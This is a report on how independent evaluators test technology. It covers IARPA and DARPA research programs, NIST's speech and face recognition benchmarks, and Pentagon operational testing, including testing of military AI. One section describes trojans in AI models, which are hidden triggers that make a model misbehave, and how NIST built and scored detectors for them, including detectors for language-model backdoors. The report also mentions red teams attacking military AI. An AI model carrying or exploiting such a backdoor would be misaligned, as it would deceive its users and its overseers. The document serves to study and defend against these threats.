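IARPA used the Babel scores to decide the status of each team. Maxwell writes that performers "may be de-selected" because of their results and that a whole program's continuation can depend on them. Neither Maxwell nor the Babel account names a team that lost its place, so they show that IARPA could remove teams but not how often it did.

DARPA made a similar threat in GALE, a 2000s program to translate Arabic and Chinese. It hired teams led by IBM, SRI International and BBN Technologies, and each year it could drop the worst performer or close the program, according to the Southeast Missourian's *High-tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*. All three companies were still taking part in GALE's third year. DARPA had just given BBN another $5 million to help it reach its accuracy goals in Mandarin, as reported in Speech Technology's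 *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*. BBN had met its goals for the first two years, but the payment shows that an agency can respond to a difficult target by spending more on a team as well as by dropping it.

IARPA enforced its minimum score in OpenCLIR, a public contest on searching foreign-language text and speech. Only five of the 37 registered teams reached the final evaluation, which NIST scored. No team met the minimum for speech, and ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Winners of the OpenCLIR challenge* lists winners only in the text category. But refusing a prize is easier than ending a contract, because the agency has not yet invested years of work in the contestants.

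### How testers hide the answers

Sequestered test data is material that developers never see before they are scored on it. HIATUS went further than Babel in protecting it. Performers had to package and hand over their complete software, which the test team ran on the hidden documents. The plan was to hire about 200 people per language to write texts for the hidden set and about 50 others for a practice set, with nobody contributing to both. After a test, the test team could release a small part of the hidden set so that performers could study their mistakes. If a hired writer's text was released, the team would remove all of that writer's other texts from the hidden set.

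The test team was also to score each performer's disguising software by how much it reduced the success of rival performers' identification software, so no performer could do well by tuning its disguising software to fool its own identification software. At the end of the first two phases, the test team would pool the data that each performer had collected and share it with all of them, making later differences in score more likely to reflect better methods rather than larger collections of data.

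HIATUS had less separation where no established measure existed. The software had to explain to a human analyst why it attributed two texts to the same author, and nobody had a standard way to score such explanations. IARPA asked the performers to propose methods and had them work out the protocol with the test team during the first phase. The performers probably knew the most about what makes a good explanation, but they were helping to design the test of their own software.

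In MATERIAL, NIST and MIT Lincoln Laboratory divided the documents into three sets: one with answers so that teams could score themselves, one for studying errors in detail, and one that stayed hidden for NIST to score. Rubino describes an extra test in which English-speaking judges saw only a short summary of each document the software found. The summaries could raise a team's score by helping judges reject irrelevant documents, or lower it by leading them to reject relevant ones. This let IARPA measure whether the whole system helped its user, instead of scoring the speech recognition and translation separately.

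Hidden test material can be physical samples as well as computer data. *Targeted Evaluation of Ionizing Radiation Exposure (TEI-REX)*, a solicitation the U.S. Army Research Office issued with IARPA, calls for methods of estimating a radiation dose from hair or skin without drawing blood. The independent test teams first send each performer up to 25 unexposed samples and up to 50 with known doses, for practice. They then send up to 500 samples in a round, most with the dose withheld, and the performer has 60 days to analyse them. The first phase has two such rounds, one to set a baseline and one to measure progress. Rounds in the third phase have fewer than 100 samples, chosen to resemble real cases, and according to the solicitation these results will lack "strong statistical confidence".

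TEI-REX performers also score their methods on their own samples and report the results every month. The program therefore gets two estimates of how well each method works, one from its developer and one from a blind test. Comparing them could show how much researchers overrate their own methods, but a gap could also arise because the two estimates use different samples.

This preparation is expensive. Babel's teams received 40 to 80 hours of transcribed speech in each language, and the TEI-REX testers have to obtain and irradiate hundreds of samples. In 2017, IARPA said testing took about 25% of its budget, far more than the roughly 3% of software spending that the Space Shuttle program gave to its outside checkers. The comparison is loose, partly because IARPA's testers also produce data that the funded teams use for development.

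### Three DARPA programs on AI

DARPA has organised AI testing in different ways. Its In the Moment program, which opened to bidders in 2022, concerns software for decisions such as which casualties to treat first. The first phase covers small military units and the second covers mass-casualty events, according to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023). Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology won contracts to study how human decision-makers differ from one another.

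HigherGov's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), an entry in a database of government contracts, lists separate teams for building the decision-making software, designing the evaluation and handling outreach. The evaluators' design must include decision-makers known to be misaligned, meaning that their attributes do not match the ones wanted. This helps check the test itself, because a valid measure of alignment should not give those people good scores.

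AI Quantified also makes testing a technical area. Some funded teams develop mathematical theories that predict how an AI model will behave, with guaranteed limits on the error. The software company Kitware leads the testing under a $3.7 million contract, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It is building a toolkit that runs current, full-scale models on large datasets and checks whether the predictions hold. Kitware is also designing "evaluation cards" that record what a developer claims for a system and under what conditions. Developers who fill in the cards before the test will find it harder to reinterpret a claim that fails.

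DARPA pays both Kitware and the theorists, so Kitware depends on DARPA for its fee rather than on the theorists. Kitware has also worked on other AI programs for DARPA and IARPA. A company in this position has good reason to keep the agencies satisfied, and it has fewer protections than a government laboratory if it disappoints them.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) keeps the central testing role closed to bidders. The program is developing a red team, which plays the part of an enemy to find out how vulnerable military AI systems are in realistic conditions. DARPA said proposals for the red team's role "will not be considered for award" because a government team will fill it. That team may include federally funded research and development centers, university-affiliated research centers, national laboratories and government specialists.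 Existing research performers supply the vehicles and drones that it tests.

SABER separates development from testing by reserving the test team for government participants. Outside bidders could compete only to develop the red team's tools or to combine them into one toolkit. A lead bidder could propose for either job "but not both", a rule that separates the two development jobs from each other.

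Even so, the separation is incomplete. The government team is independent of the people who built the vehicles and drones, so it has no obvious reason to go easy on them. But it also helps develop the red team's tools, uses them in the exercises, and assesses their effect. DARPA measures the program by how much the attacks degrade a system and how much time and money they take, and it acknowledges that this metric "more directly measures the performance" of the government team. The target is a 40% improvement over the first experiment by the ninth month of each exercise. The government team runs both the first experiment and the later ones, so it produces the scores by which DARPA judges its improvement, and the solicitation provides for no outside check on them.

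### One manager on both sides

Of the five questions at the start of this report, these programs do best on what the evaluator may see. HIATUS performers had to deliver their whole system and provide the source code on request, and the test team could retrain the models. The government can write such access into the contract because it is paying for the work.

The evaluators are less independent in who chooses and pays them. IARPA picks and funds both the testers and the developers they test, and Maxwell describes test teams at both DARPA and IARPA as working under the program manager. The firms that checked the Shuttle's software were in the same position.

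The HIATUS test team's scores go to every funded team and to officials elsewhere in the government, so a manager would find it hard to hide a team's bad result from its rivals. The public depends more on what the agency decides to release. A team with a bad result may lose its funding for the next phase, but the officials who decide that are the same ones who chose the team.

A program manager who has persuaded an agency to back an idea naturally wants it to succeed, and the rules give the manager many ways to help. HIATUS testers carry out evaluations "at the direction of" the manager, who can also add test data. IARPA may change the evaluation method at any time, and in TEI-REX it may remove a target. In Babel, an analysis of why some languages were harder than others helped the manager choose languages for later periods, based on how well the systems were likely to perform. A manager could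 use that knowledge to make the next test harder or easier, and someone who saw only the final scores would not know which.

This freedom makes sense because nobody knows at the start of a research program what will prove possible. A target that looked sensible in the solicitation may turn out to be trivial or hopeless, and a manager who could not change it would waste the remaining years and money.

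Competition among teams also limits the harm from a manager's stake in the program's success. A manager with four teams can drop the weakest and still have a successful program, so the manager has a strong interest in ranking the teams accurately. The manager has a weaker interest in holding them all to a strict standard, because if every team falls short, the manager must either report a failed program or lower the target. The scores from these programs are therefore better evidence that one team's method beat another's than that any method is good enough to use.

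The testers share some of the manager's incentives. If poor results end a program, the test team's work on it ends too. Maxwell notes that test teams are often responsible for moving a successful technology into use, and recommends expanding that role. This makes practical sense because the testers know the systems well, but it gives them another reason to hope that the technology works. One advantage of using NIST is that it has its own management and plenty of other work, so it has less to lose from a poor score.

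## How does NIST test systems it did not build?

NIST has tested other organisations' software for DARPA since the 1980s, when it was the National Bureau of Standards. It started with speech recognition, and its later tests for IARPA's Babel and MATERIAL programs use the method it developed for that work. It also tests face recognition software that companies submit voluntarily. NIST can measure these systems in great detail but has no power to keep a bad one off the market.

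### A common test for speech recognition

When the US government resumed funding speech and language research in the mid-1980s, the field had a poor reputation. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, had complained that "glamour and any deceit" blinded both funders and the researchers they funded. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), the new programs guarded against this by having NIST, as a neutral agent, apply an objective measure to data that all the teams shared. A 2011 conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) describes the original aim more bluntly as an attempt "to ensure against fraud".

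Researchers call this arrangement the common task method, and slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2020) describe it. Before the work starts, the organisers consult researchers, then publish a detailed task definition and an evaluation plan. NIST writes the scoring software and publishes that too. Every team gets the same training data and a practice test, while the organisers hold back the data for the real test. When the results come out, the teams must explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

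The usual measure for speech is the word error rate. The scoring software compares a system's transcript with a human one and counts the words that the system got wrong (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*). It divides the total by the number of words in the human transcript (*N*):

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

If someone says "send the report today" and the system writes "send a report", one of the four spoken words is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 50%.

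NIST (2000) published the following results for English telephone conversations. The figures are percentages of the 42,993 words in the test recordings.

| System | Wrong words | Missing words | Added words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge University | 15.2 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 25.4 |
| AT&T | 18.3 | 8.2 | 2.5 | 29.0 |
| BBN | 17.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 29.1 |
| Dragon (1998 system) | 19.2 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 30.0 |
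| SRI | 19.5 | 6.9 | 3.7 | 30.2 |
| Mississippi State | 32.7 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 49.1 |

The AT&T and BBN figures come from corrected runs, which both companies submitted after finding faults in their first ones. NIST kept the faulty runs in the release, with "bug" in their names. A developer reporting on its own system could have left them out without saying so.

Dragon entered the system it had used in the 1998 evaluation, which allows a comparison across two years on the same recordings. The leading system, Cambridge's, made about 15% fewer errors than Dragon's older one, while those from AT&T, BBN and SRI were roughly level with Dragon's, so the leader had improved much more than the rest of the field. On news broadcasts, an easier task, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year.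 Some of that drop could be due to easier recordings, because a test that relies on withheld material needs new material each time.

Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many acceptable translations. In DARPA's GALE program, NIST measured how many edits a translation needed before it was fluent and accurate. NIST's *Past Projects* calls NIST the program's "independent evaluator". It also lists more than a dozen other DARPA and IARPA programs and related public contests, the latest of which ended in 2025.

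### How NIST tests face recognition

In its speech tests, NIST scored transcripts that the teams produced themselves. For face recognition, NIST runs the developers' software itself. This program was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023 and is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

NIST's *FRVT Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* allows any organisation to enter its face recognition test. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* explains that a developer first adapts its software to NIST's published interface, then checks that it works. The developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST runs it on photographs the developer has never seen, without retraining or adjusting it, and publishes the results under the developer's name. Developers agree to this when they enter, so they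 cannot withhold a poor score as some did on Chatbot Arena.

NIST used to hold its facial recognition test every two to four years. Companies wanted it more often, and in 2017 NIST began accepting software at any time, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Neurotechnology, a participant, says that developers can now enter once every three months and that NIST's results table lists 451 of them. A developer that enters repeatedly could learn from its scores which changes happen to suit NIST's photographs, and the three-month wait slows that down.

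In the simplest version of the test, the software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software declares that both show the same person. This can go wrong in two ways:

- The false match rate is the proportion of pairs showing *different* people that the software accepts as the same person.
- The false non-match rate is the proportion of pairs showing the *same* person that it rejects.

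Suppose the software gives each of ten pairs of photographs a score out of 100. The five pairs that show the same person score 92, 88, 81, 74 and 58, and the five that show different people score 66, 41, 33, 20 and 12. With a threshold of 70, the software wrongly rejects the same-person pair that scored 58, so its false non-match rate is one in five, or 20%, and its false match rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 55 makes the software accept that pair, but it also wrongly accepts the different-person pair that scored 66. The false non-match rate falls to zero and the false match rate rises to 20%. No threshold removes both errors, so a buyer learns very little from a developer that quotes only one of the rates.

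Which error matters more depends on the use. On a phone, a second try usually fixes a false non-match, while a false match lets a stranger in. When police or border officials search a database, a false match can lead to a false accusation.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

By the late 2010s, critics of face recognition were warning that it worked less well for some groups of people. Much of the debate relied on two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which is a different task from recognising the person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured recognition itself by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Few outside evaluators could have assembled this collection, which came from US government operations: police mugshots, applications for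 immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of ten, and sometimes by more than 100. In the good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers, however, did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates. Rates were two to five times higher for women than for men, and also higher for children and the elderly. False non-match rates differed much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three, and those differences varied more from one algorithm to another.

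A system normally uses one threshold for everybody, so groups with different scores can be treated differently. If the software gives two strangers from one group a higher score than two strangers from another, a threshold that is strict for the second group may be lax for the first. Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies for adjusting the threshold to give each group the same false match rate, which hides the problem.

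The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, emphasised that the most accurate technologies in the study showed "undetectable" demographic differences and said this called claims of inherent bias into question. Some search algorithms, including Idemia's, did have undetectable differences in false positives, but NIST found demographic differences in most of the algorithms it tested. It published more than 1,200 pages of charts, mostly with one chart per algorithm, so a buyer could look up a particular product's developer instead of relying on a summary of the results.

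The study is seven years old, and developers have replaced their algorithms many times since. NIST published newer results for one-to-one matching in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the top performers had barely changed since January, apart from a strong new entry from the US company ROC. Iris ID and the Vietnamese company FPT Telecom entered for the first time.

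### Building the test for tampered AI models

TrojAI, an IARPA program that started in 2020, gave NIST a more difficult job. A trojan is a hidden change to an AI model that makes it misbehave when a particular trigger appears. For example, a model that reads street signs might work normally until somebody puts a certain sticker on a sign. IARPA paid teams of researchers to write software that could detect trojans in finished models. NIST could not collect tampered models as it had collected photographs, so it had to make them.

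*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test team trained 19,264 models over the program, about half of them with trojans. In most rounds, the team divided the models into three sets. It released the first for training and kept the second on NIST's computers for scoring. It also withheld the third, in case teams used their repeated scores on the second to infer the answers.

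Each team packaged its detector as a single file and uploaded it. NIST ran the file on an isolated machine with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. A team could try again after about 12 hours. NIST considered sending the hidden models to the teams instead but rejected the idea because researchers might then have solved some problems by hand, as the Babel teams could have done.

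Detectors gave each model a probability of containing a trojan. The first scoring rule, cross-entropy, heavily penalised confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 90% chance of having a trojan brought a penalty of 2.3 points, while giving it 99.9% brought 6.9. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid extreme values, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding trojans. NIST eventually switched its main measure to the AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

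Some detectors did well by this measure. Purdue University scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in 11 rounds from 2020 to early 2023, using a method that works backwards from a model to reconstruct its trigger. Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.95. These figures come from rounds that suited the method, and detectors often failed on models from other rounds. One team's entry for December 2020 worked well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. In a separate check on the February 2021 round, the detectors did better on the released models than on the hidden ones, as expected. They did no better on the scoring set than on the third set, so there was no sign that teams had extracted the answers.

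Scores from the first round on large language models, in April 2024, should be interpreted more cautiously. Four teams got a perfect 1.0, but the test had only 12 models, and NIST had included a tampered model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept a less reliable one. Evaluators later ran the same four detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out because their trojans were less reliable. The scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the same kind of check lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

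Hiding the test models stopped the teams from memorising the answers, but the scores still measured performance only on the kinds of tampering NIST had chosen to include. Some of the clean models had also picked up false associations from their training data, such as linking cows with grass, which a detector could mistake for trojans. The test team had to make its clean models as accurate as it could, so that detectors would not score well by spotting bad training.

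TrojAI later asked teams to remove trojans as well as find them. The score, called fidelity, is the share of successful attacks that the repair eliminates multiplied by the share of normal performance that the model keeps. A repair that stops 80% of attacks and keeps 90% of performance scores 0.72. A method from SRI scored at least 0.94 on image models, but the best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored only 0.52 on language models. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say that large language models make the traditional detection methods obsolete.

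IARPA's program manager, the testers and the teams they tested wrote the final report, which calls the program a success. But they also published the results that made the detectors look weak.

### What a NIST score does not settle

NIST does not approve or certify the products it tests. Its face recognition reports, such as *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), carry a disclaimer that naming a product does not imply "recommendation or endorsement". Companies still advertise their scores. ROC (2025) announced that it was the top American vendor in NIST's evaluation, which the company called the national benchmark for face recognition.

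Developers also enter voluntarily. A company that expects to do badly can stay out and not appear in NIST's tables. Buyers have more influence than NIST over whether companies enter. Biometric Update notes that a NIST evaluation is a basic expectation or an explicit requirement in many public and private contracts, so a company that wants those contracts has to enter. Any penalty for a bad score comes from customers, if they read the results and can go elsewhere, which the people in the photographs usually cannot do.

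A good score may not apply to the product on sale. Grother and colleagues describe the algorithms in the 2019 study as prototypes that developers did not necessarily sell. A company could submit its most accurate version and sell a faster or older one, and readers could not tell from the published results. The study also used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet, so it provides little evidence of how the software performs on them. Grother and colleagues advise operators of face recognition systems to measure accuracy on their own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory.

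Speech researchers knew about this gap by 2000. In a slide from that year, ISIP, the Mississippi State group that came last in the 2000 telephone test, wrote that systems typically perform two to four times worse in the field than in an evaluation. The slide gives no data for this, but ISIP built such systems and had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

### Do fixed tests narrow research?

Some researchers disliked the common task method from the start. According to the University of Pennsylvania slides, they complained that it was "like being in first grade again", with instructions to follow and one test after another. Skeptics in Pierce's tradition thought that careful measurement would not help a hopeless project.

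Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, later complained that papers were reporting "better and better numbers, but less and less insight", and that the literature was turning into "a giant leaderboard". Once a test becomes popular, a team that can raise its score by adjusting a known method has less reason to try a new one, which will probably score worse at first. The adjusted probabilities in TrojAI are a small example, and face recognition is a more serious one. In 2017, NIST began giving developers figures on demographic differences, hoping that developers would reduce those differences. But Grother and colleagues acknowledge that a prime incentive for developers in NIST's tests was to lower false non-matches overall, while the largest demographic differences were in false matches. They planned to change how they reported accuracy so that developers would have a reason to work on false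 matches too.

The slides' answer to the early critics is "But it worked." Error rates fell, and good ideas could spread between laboratories because teams had to reveal their methods. According to the AAAS abstract, common tasks also made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. These benefits are plausible, but the people describing them helped build the system. The Linguistic Data Consortium, for instance, distributes data for these evaluations. Nobody can test whether speech recognition in the 1990s would have improved more slowly, or in a more interesting direction, without common tasks.

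Test designers can also limit the narrowing by changing the task. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes how its speech tests between 2002 and 2009 moved from broadcasts and telephone calls towards meetings, and from transcribing words to working out who had spoken them. TrojAI's testers gave teams progressively fewer models to train on, with just one clean and one tampered model in some later rounds, to push them towards more general methods. Changing a test makes its scores harder to compare from year to year, so a sponsor who wants to see steady progress may prefer to keep the test the same.

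## What powers does the Pentagon's operational test office have?

The Defense Department may not begin full-rate production of a major weapon until DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, has reported to Congress on how the weapon performed in realistic tests. NIST, by contrast, publishes its scores and leaves buyers to act on them.

Congress created the office in 1983 after losing confidence in the armed services' judgment of their own weapons. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), traces the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to an Army anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that did badly in tests. Two years later, the new office had an early chance to use its powers on the same gun.

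### The Sergeant York gun

The Army wanted the Sergeant York gun to protect troops near the front from helicopters and attack aircraft. It planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion and to have the first in service six and a half years after the program began in 1977. According to *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the Army hoped to save time by testing less than usual before production. In 1981 the Army signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that offered three yearly batches at fixed prices. It had to accept each offer by a set date, regardless of how the gun was performing, and the good prices gave it a reason to do so. It bought the first two batches, 146 guns in all.

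Congress heard little about how the tests were going. *Statement of Henry W. Connor* (Connor, 1984), GAO testimony to a Senate committee, describes a test in which the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and travel 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds before time ran out, and it travelled less than 300 miles because its parts kept failing. In its summary for Congress, the Army said only that fewer events had taken place than planned. The Army also cancelled a seven-month reliability test because faults made the prototypes unsuitable for its testers, and the project manager and the contractor then ran a smaller one together.

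Part of the trouble was that, according to Connor, several Army groups tested weapons and reported separately, and nobody was responsible for assessing their results together. A 1985 GAO review found that other weapons, including the B-1B bomber, had also had too little operational testing before production. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn’t Die* (1984), which uses the gun's other name, alleges that the Army fitted the targets in one test with radar amplifiers, which would have made them easier for the gun's radar to find.

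By 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger also had doubts. He withheld money for the third batch and ordered a series of tests under battlefield conditions. Time magazine put the cost of the tests at $54 million.

The gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army tested, although Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including some that concerned its ability to detect targets. The operational tests, which ended in June 1985, were the first attempt to assess it in a realistic battlefield setting. The Army concluded from them that the gun performed significantly better than the weapon it would replace but still had some faults to correct. DOT&E concluded that it was only marginally better than other available air-defense weapons, ineffective, and out of action too often to be suitable for combat. Weinberger accepted DOT&E's assessment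 and cancelled the program that August. By then the Army had received 64 guns, and the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion, according to Time.

The Army and DOT&E disagreed partly because the Army compared the gun with the older weapon, while DOT&E compared it with whatever else the Army could use. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the Army's standard was easier to meet, and its evaluators worked for a service that had spent eight years on the program.

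DOT&E deserves only part of the credit for the cancellation. Weinberger had asked for the tests himself, and Congress would release more money only if he certified that the gun met its contract specifications. DOT&E also had no permanent director until April 1985 and too few staff in its first years, according to a 1988 GAO report. The law came too late to affect the first orders, so officials did not get critical information about the gun's shortcomings until its fourth year of production.

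### The Bradley and live-fire testing

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into combat, so its buyers need to know what happens to the people inside when it is hit. POGO describes the Army's tests of its survivability as unrealistic, and Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Army officials allegedly misled members of Congress about the vehicle's performance. Congress responded in October 1986 with a law on live-fire testing, which is now section 4172 of Title 10 of the US Code, the title that governs the armed forces.

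govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires testers to fire at a vehicle "configured for combat" with the kinds of munitions an enemy would probably use. The vehicle must carry all the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials that it normally would in battle. This rules out testing an empty vehicle, which may survive a hit that would set a loaded one on fire. Testers must put the main emphasis on possible casualties among the vehicle's users, and the tests must happen early enough for engineers to correct the design before production expands. Similar rules apply to missiles and munitions, which testers must fire at realistic targets.

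The Secretary of Defense can waive full live-fire testing by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Secretary must then explain how else the department will assess the weapon. The department may, for example, fire at individual components and combine the results with computer models and combat data. The law makes the Secretary responsible for the tests and for reporting on them to Congress, while DOT&E's director monitors and reviews them.

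### What the law allows the director to do

Section 139 of Title 10, as published on govinfo, sets up the office under a civilian director. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation, and can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director can speak directly to the Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary without anyone else's approval, and is independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. The director may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it, so the office does not have to judge a design it helped correct.

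Most of the director's power comes from section 4171, which PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces in full. A major weapon normally starts with low-rate production, a small run that supplies units for testing and lets the factory get started. Operational testing cannot begin until the director approves the test plan and its funding in writing. The director also decides how many units the department must buy for the test. The test must take place in the field, and an assessment based only on computer models, simulations or documents does not count.

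Afterwards the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The opinion on adequacy matters because a weapon can do well in a test that was too easy. The report goes to the Secretary, two under secretaries and the defense committees in Congress. The committees must receive it in "precisely the same form" as the Secretary did. The Secretary can attach comments but cannot edit it, which prevents the kind of omission that Connor found in the Army's summaries. The department may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report.

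The director can refuse to approve a test plan they find inadequate, and the program then cannot complete the test it needs for full production. This can delay a weapon, and the Pentagon and its critics disagree about how often it does and at what cost. The director cannot cancel a weapon, however. The law requires the director to report before the decision on full production, but production can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable. The department can also start using a weapon before that decision, in which case the director must report as soon as practicable.

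The law also limits developers' role in testing. A contractor's employees may not help conduct the operational test of their own company's weapon unless they will do the same work when the armed forces use it in combat. A company that helped develop the weapon may not help decide what data to collect or how to assess performance. DOT&E may not hire such a company as an adviser on the test unless the director explains in writing how the company will stay impartial, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews each waiver. In a five-day test of the Sergeant York in 1984, by contrast, the contractor maintained and repaired the guns and processed the test data.

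### Who runs the tests

DOT&E conducts few of the tests it reports on. Each major weapon has a program office, which manages the developer's contract and pays for the operational test out of the weapon's budget. The service that wants the weapon has a test agency, which plans the test and carries it out with troops. GAO lists these agencies as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and an Air Force counterpart.

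DOT&E usually oversees around 235 programs, according to the Department of Defense's budget document *Operational Test and Evaluation, Defense* (2024). For each one, DOT&E's staff review the overall testing strategy, approve the plans for particular tests, watch the services prepare and carry them out, and analyse the data themselves. Section 139 gives them the access to do this. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 10, §139*, the services must report their test results, admit the director's observers, and hand over records, data and information about their computer models.

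Much of DOT&E's analysis comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs a federally funded research and development center. The institute's analysts work under contract to DOT&E, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the institute also manages DOT&E's test data repository. The contract gives a small office access to specialists who do not work for weapons manufacturers, but it also makes DOT&E dependent on an arrangement that its superiors can end. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E's staff and an end to contractor support within seven days. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should have its own repository.

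DOT&E usually has only one set of measurements, produced by the service, whereas back-checkers in the Gujarat experiment returned to the factory and took a second reading. If the service chose easy test conditions, reanalysing the data will not reveal how the weapon performs in difficult ones. For this reason, DOT&E's approval of the test plan matters as much as its final report, and the director can send observers.

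### Testing military AI

Congress designed this sequence for weapons that change little after testing, but engineers keep retraining AI models. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the National Academies report on Air Force testing described earlier, warns that new data can make a model worse if the data is corrupted or an enemy has tampered with it.

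The National Academies committee concluded that AI needs "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users. It found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to change AI testing across the department. It recommended that these leaders appoint a senior official to make such changes.

To keep testers independent when they work this closely with developers, DOT&E lets the two sides share most of their data while the testers keep some back. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E wrote, divides the data into four sets:

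- Developers use the training set to teach the model.
- They use the validation set to check its learning and adjust its settings.
- Developers and testers share the test set, so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
- Testers withhold the independent test set, which has no examples in common with the other three.

The independent set should represent real military conditions, including faulty inputs and situations unlike those in the training data. It should also grow over time.

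Under this manual, testers can learn far more about a model than NIST learns about face recognition software. The program manager must give them the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers also help shape the contract, so that the government can obtain the trained model and enough detail about the training to check the developer's results. But the manager helps set up the "trusted agent" who maintains the test data, which gives the program office a role in keeping that data from its own contractor. After the armed forces start using the system, the manager needs a plan that states what would trigger another operational test.

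The manual, which DOT&E issued in December 2024, excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until methods for testing them matured. The exclusion covers the kind of model behind today's chatbots and AI agents.

A different Pentagon office, responsible for developmental testing, published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September 2025. It is mainly for independent government teams that test drones and other machines that can act without continuous human control. Because there is no operator to correct mistakes, designers, developers and testers bear more of the responsibility for safety. Testers often receive requirements too vague to test. They may also be unable to see how an AI component reaches its decisions, and so cannot know how it will behave in situations they have not tried.

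The guidebook recommends testing throughout development and again after the government accepts the system. It also recommends that testers attack the system as an enemy would, and that software monitor the system's behaviour while it operates. These recommendations are not binding, and the guidebook does not assign responsibilities. It does not cover software that advises people but takes no physical action. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers AI-enabled systems more generally.

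In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies to propose a common system for testing AI. Peck reports in Military Times that the unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wanted a "harness" that could connect to any contractor's model and assess new models as they came out. It would compare how well people, AI and the two together carried out a mission, simulate failing networks, and launch automated attacks on the models. The unit asked for a design that gave no vendor a systematic advantage. A shared harness could make evaluations faster and easier to compare. But its builder might also sell AI models or work with companies that do, so the Pentagon would need conflict-of-interest rules like those for operational tests of weapons.

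Congress has loosened the rules for software. Section 218 of the defense act of December 2025, which PolicyRisk prints in its notes to section 4171, exempts new programs for software and certain related hardware from initial operational testing and lets the Secretary add other programs. Each service combines developmental and operational testing in one strategy and can use the developer's data, with a process for validating it independently "if needed". For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E gets unrestricted access to all raw test data throughout the program's life, but it may not demand a particular test plan or require its approval before testing starts.

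This arrangement is close to what the National Academies committee wanted, and it should let DOT&E notice problems sooner than a single test late in development would. It also means the department no longer has to stop and wait for DOT&E's opinion. If a service collects too little data, or tests only under easy conditions, DOT&E can criticise the strategy but cannot delay testing until the service improves the strategy.

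### How independent is the office?

A program office cannot choose a more lenient evaluator than DOT&E, but a service can sometimes get less evaluation by using the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track process outside DOT&E's formal mandate. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), an account of GAO's findings, reports that DOT&E's list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programs in February 2026. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use fast-track routes to avoid legally required tests.

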